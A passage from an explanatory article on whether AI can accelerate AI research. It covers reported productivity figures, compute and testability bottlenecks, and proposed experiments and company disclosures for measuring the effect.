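| Productivity gain from AI, as surveyed technical workers estimated it | METR | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | About 8 times as many |
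| How often a Claude model beat human researchers at research decisions | Anthropic | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for 2025 models |
| Share of research compute spent on running AI coders, over six months | OpenAI | 100 times as large |

None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Writing eight times as much code doesn't mean making eight times as many discoveries, and OpenAI's figure measures an input. It does show that AI systems that do research have begun to use chips that could otherwise run experiments. People's estimates of their own productivity are also a weak guide. An influential experiment in 2025 found that AI tools made engineers less productive.

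The gains may also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to test, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where they are hard to test, such as designing a new kind of network. As with AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication, the parts that don't improve limit the overall gain. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the whole becomes slightly less than twice as efficient. After that, progress depends almost entirely on the other process, which is the one that is hard to test. Some improvements also have limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip.

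Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest gains depend on scale, which creates a further difficulty. If a better algorithm shows its advantage only in large training runs, a company with fixed compute might invent many such algorithms and be unable to benefit from them. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods that work at large scale because compute was growing, which made those methods the ones worth looking for. With fixed compute, they might have looked for and found different ones.

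In practice, compute grows too, because more capable AI brings in more money, which developers spend on more chips for both experiments and training. This second loop could keep an acceleration going when software improvements alone could not, but construction and chip-making limit its speed.

### Experiments that could settle it

The most direct way to measure the elasticity would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this, but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers to estimate how much more progress their teams would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both.

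Doubling the labour wouldn't tell anyone much, however. With equal weights and fixed compute, the formula predicts these outputs:

| Elasticity | Twice the labour | 16 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 4.0 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 6.8 |

An experiment would have to be extremely precise to distinguish 1.33 from 1.47, but could easily distinguish 1.9 from 6.8. A company is unlikely to give one team 16 times as many human researchers, but could give it 16 times as many AI agents. That experiment would still test only the effect of more labour of the current quality, while Davidson's argument is partly about better researchers.

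Companies could also publish more of what they already know. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and how much compute they used to train each model. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what the AI researchers cost. They also want measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several model sizes, which would show how far small experiments can be trusted. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times.

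A company could measure the effect of capability on research by giving randomly chosen researchers a newer model and the rest an older one. If the models were one point apart, the threshold would be a 15% gain. Detecting that gain reliably would take about 175 researchers in each group, assuming individual output varies with a standard deviation of half the average. With models four points apart, the threshold would be a gain of about 75%, and around ten researchers in each group would be enough. Everyone would need a fixed allowance of research compute, because otherwise a few people with the better model could use chips that wouldn't be available to them if the whole company had that model.
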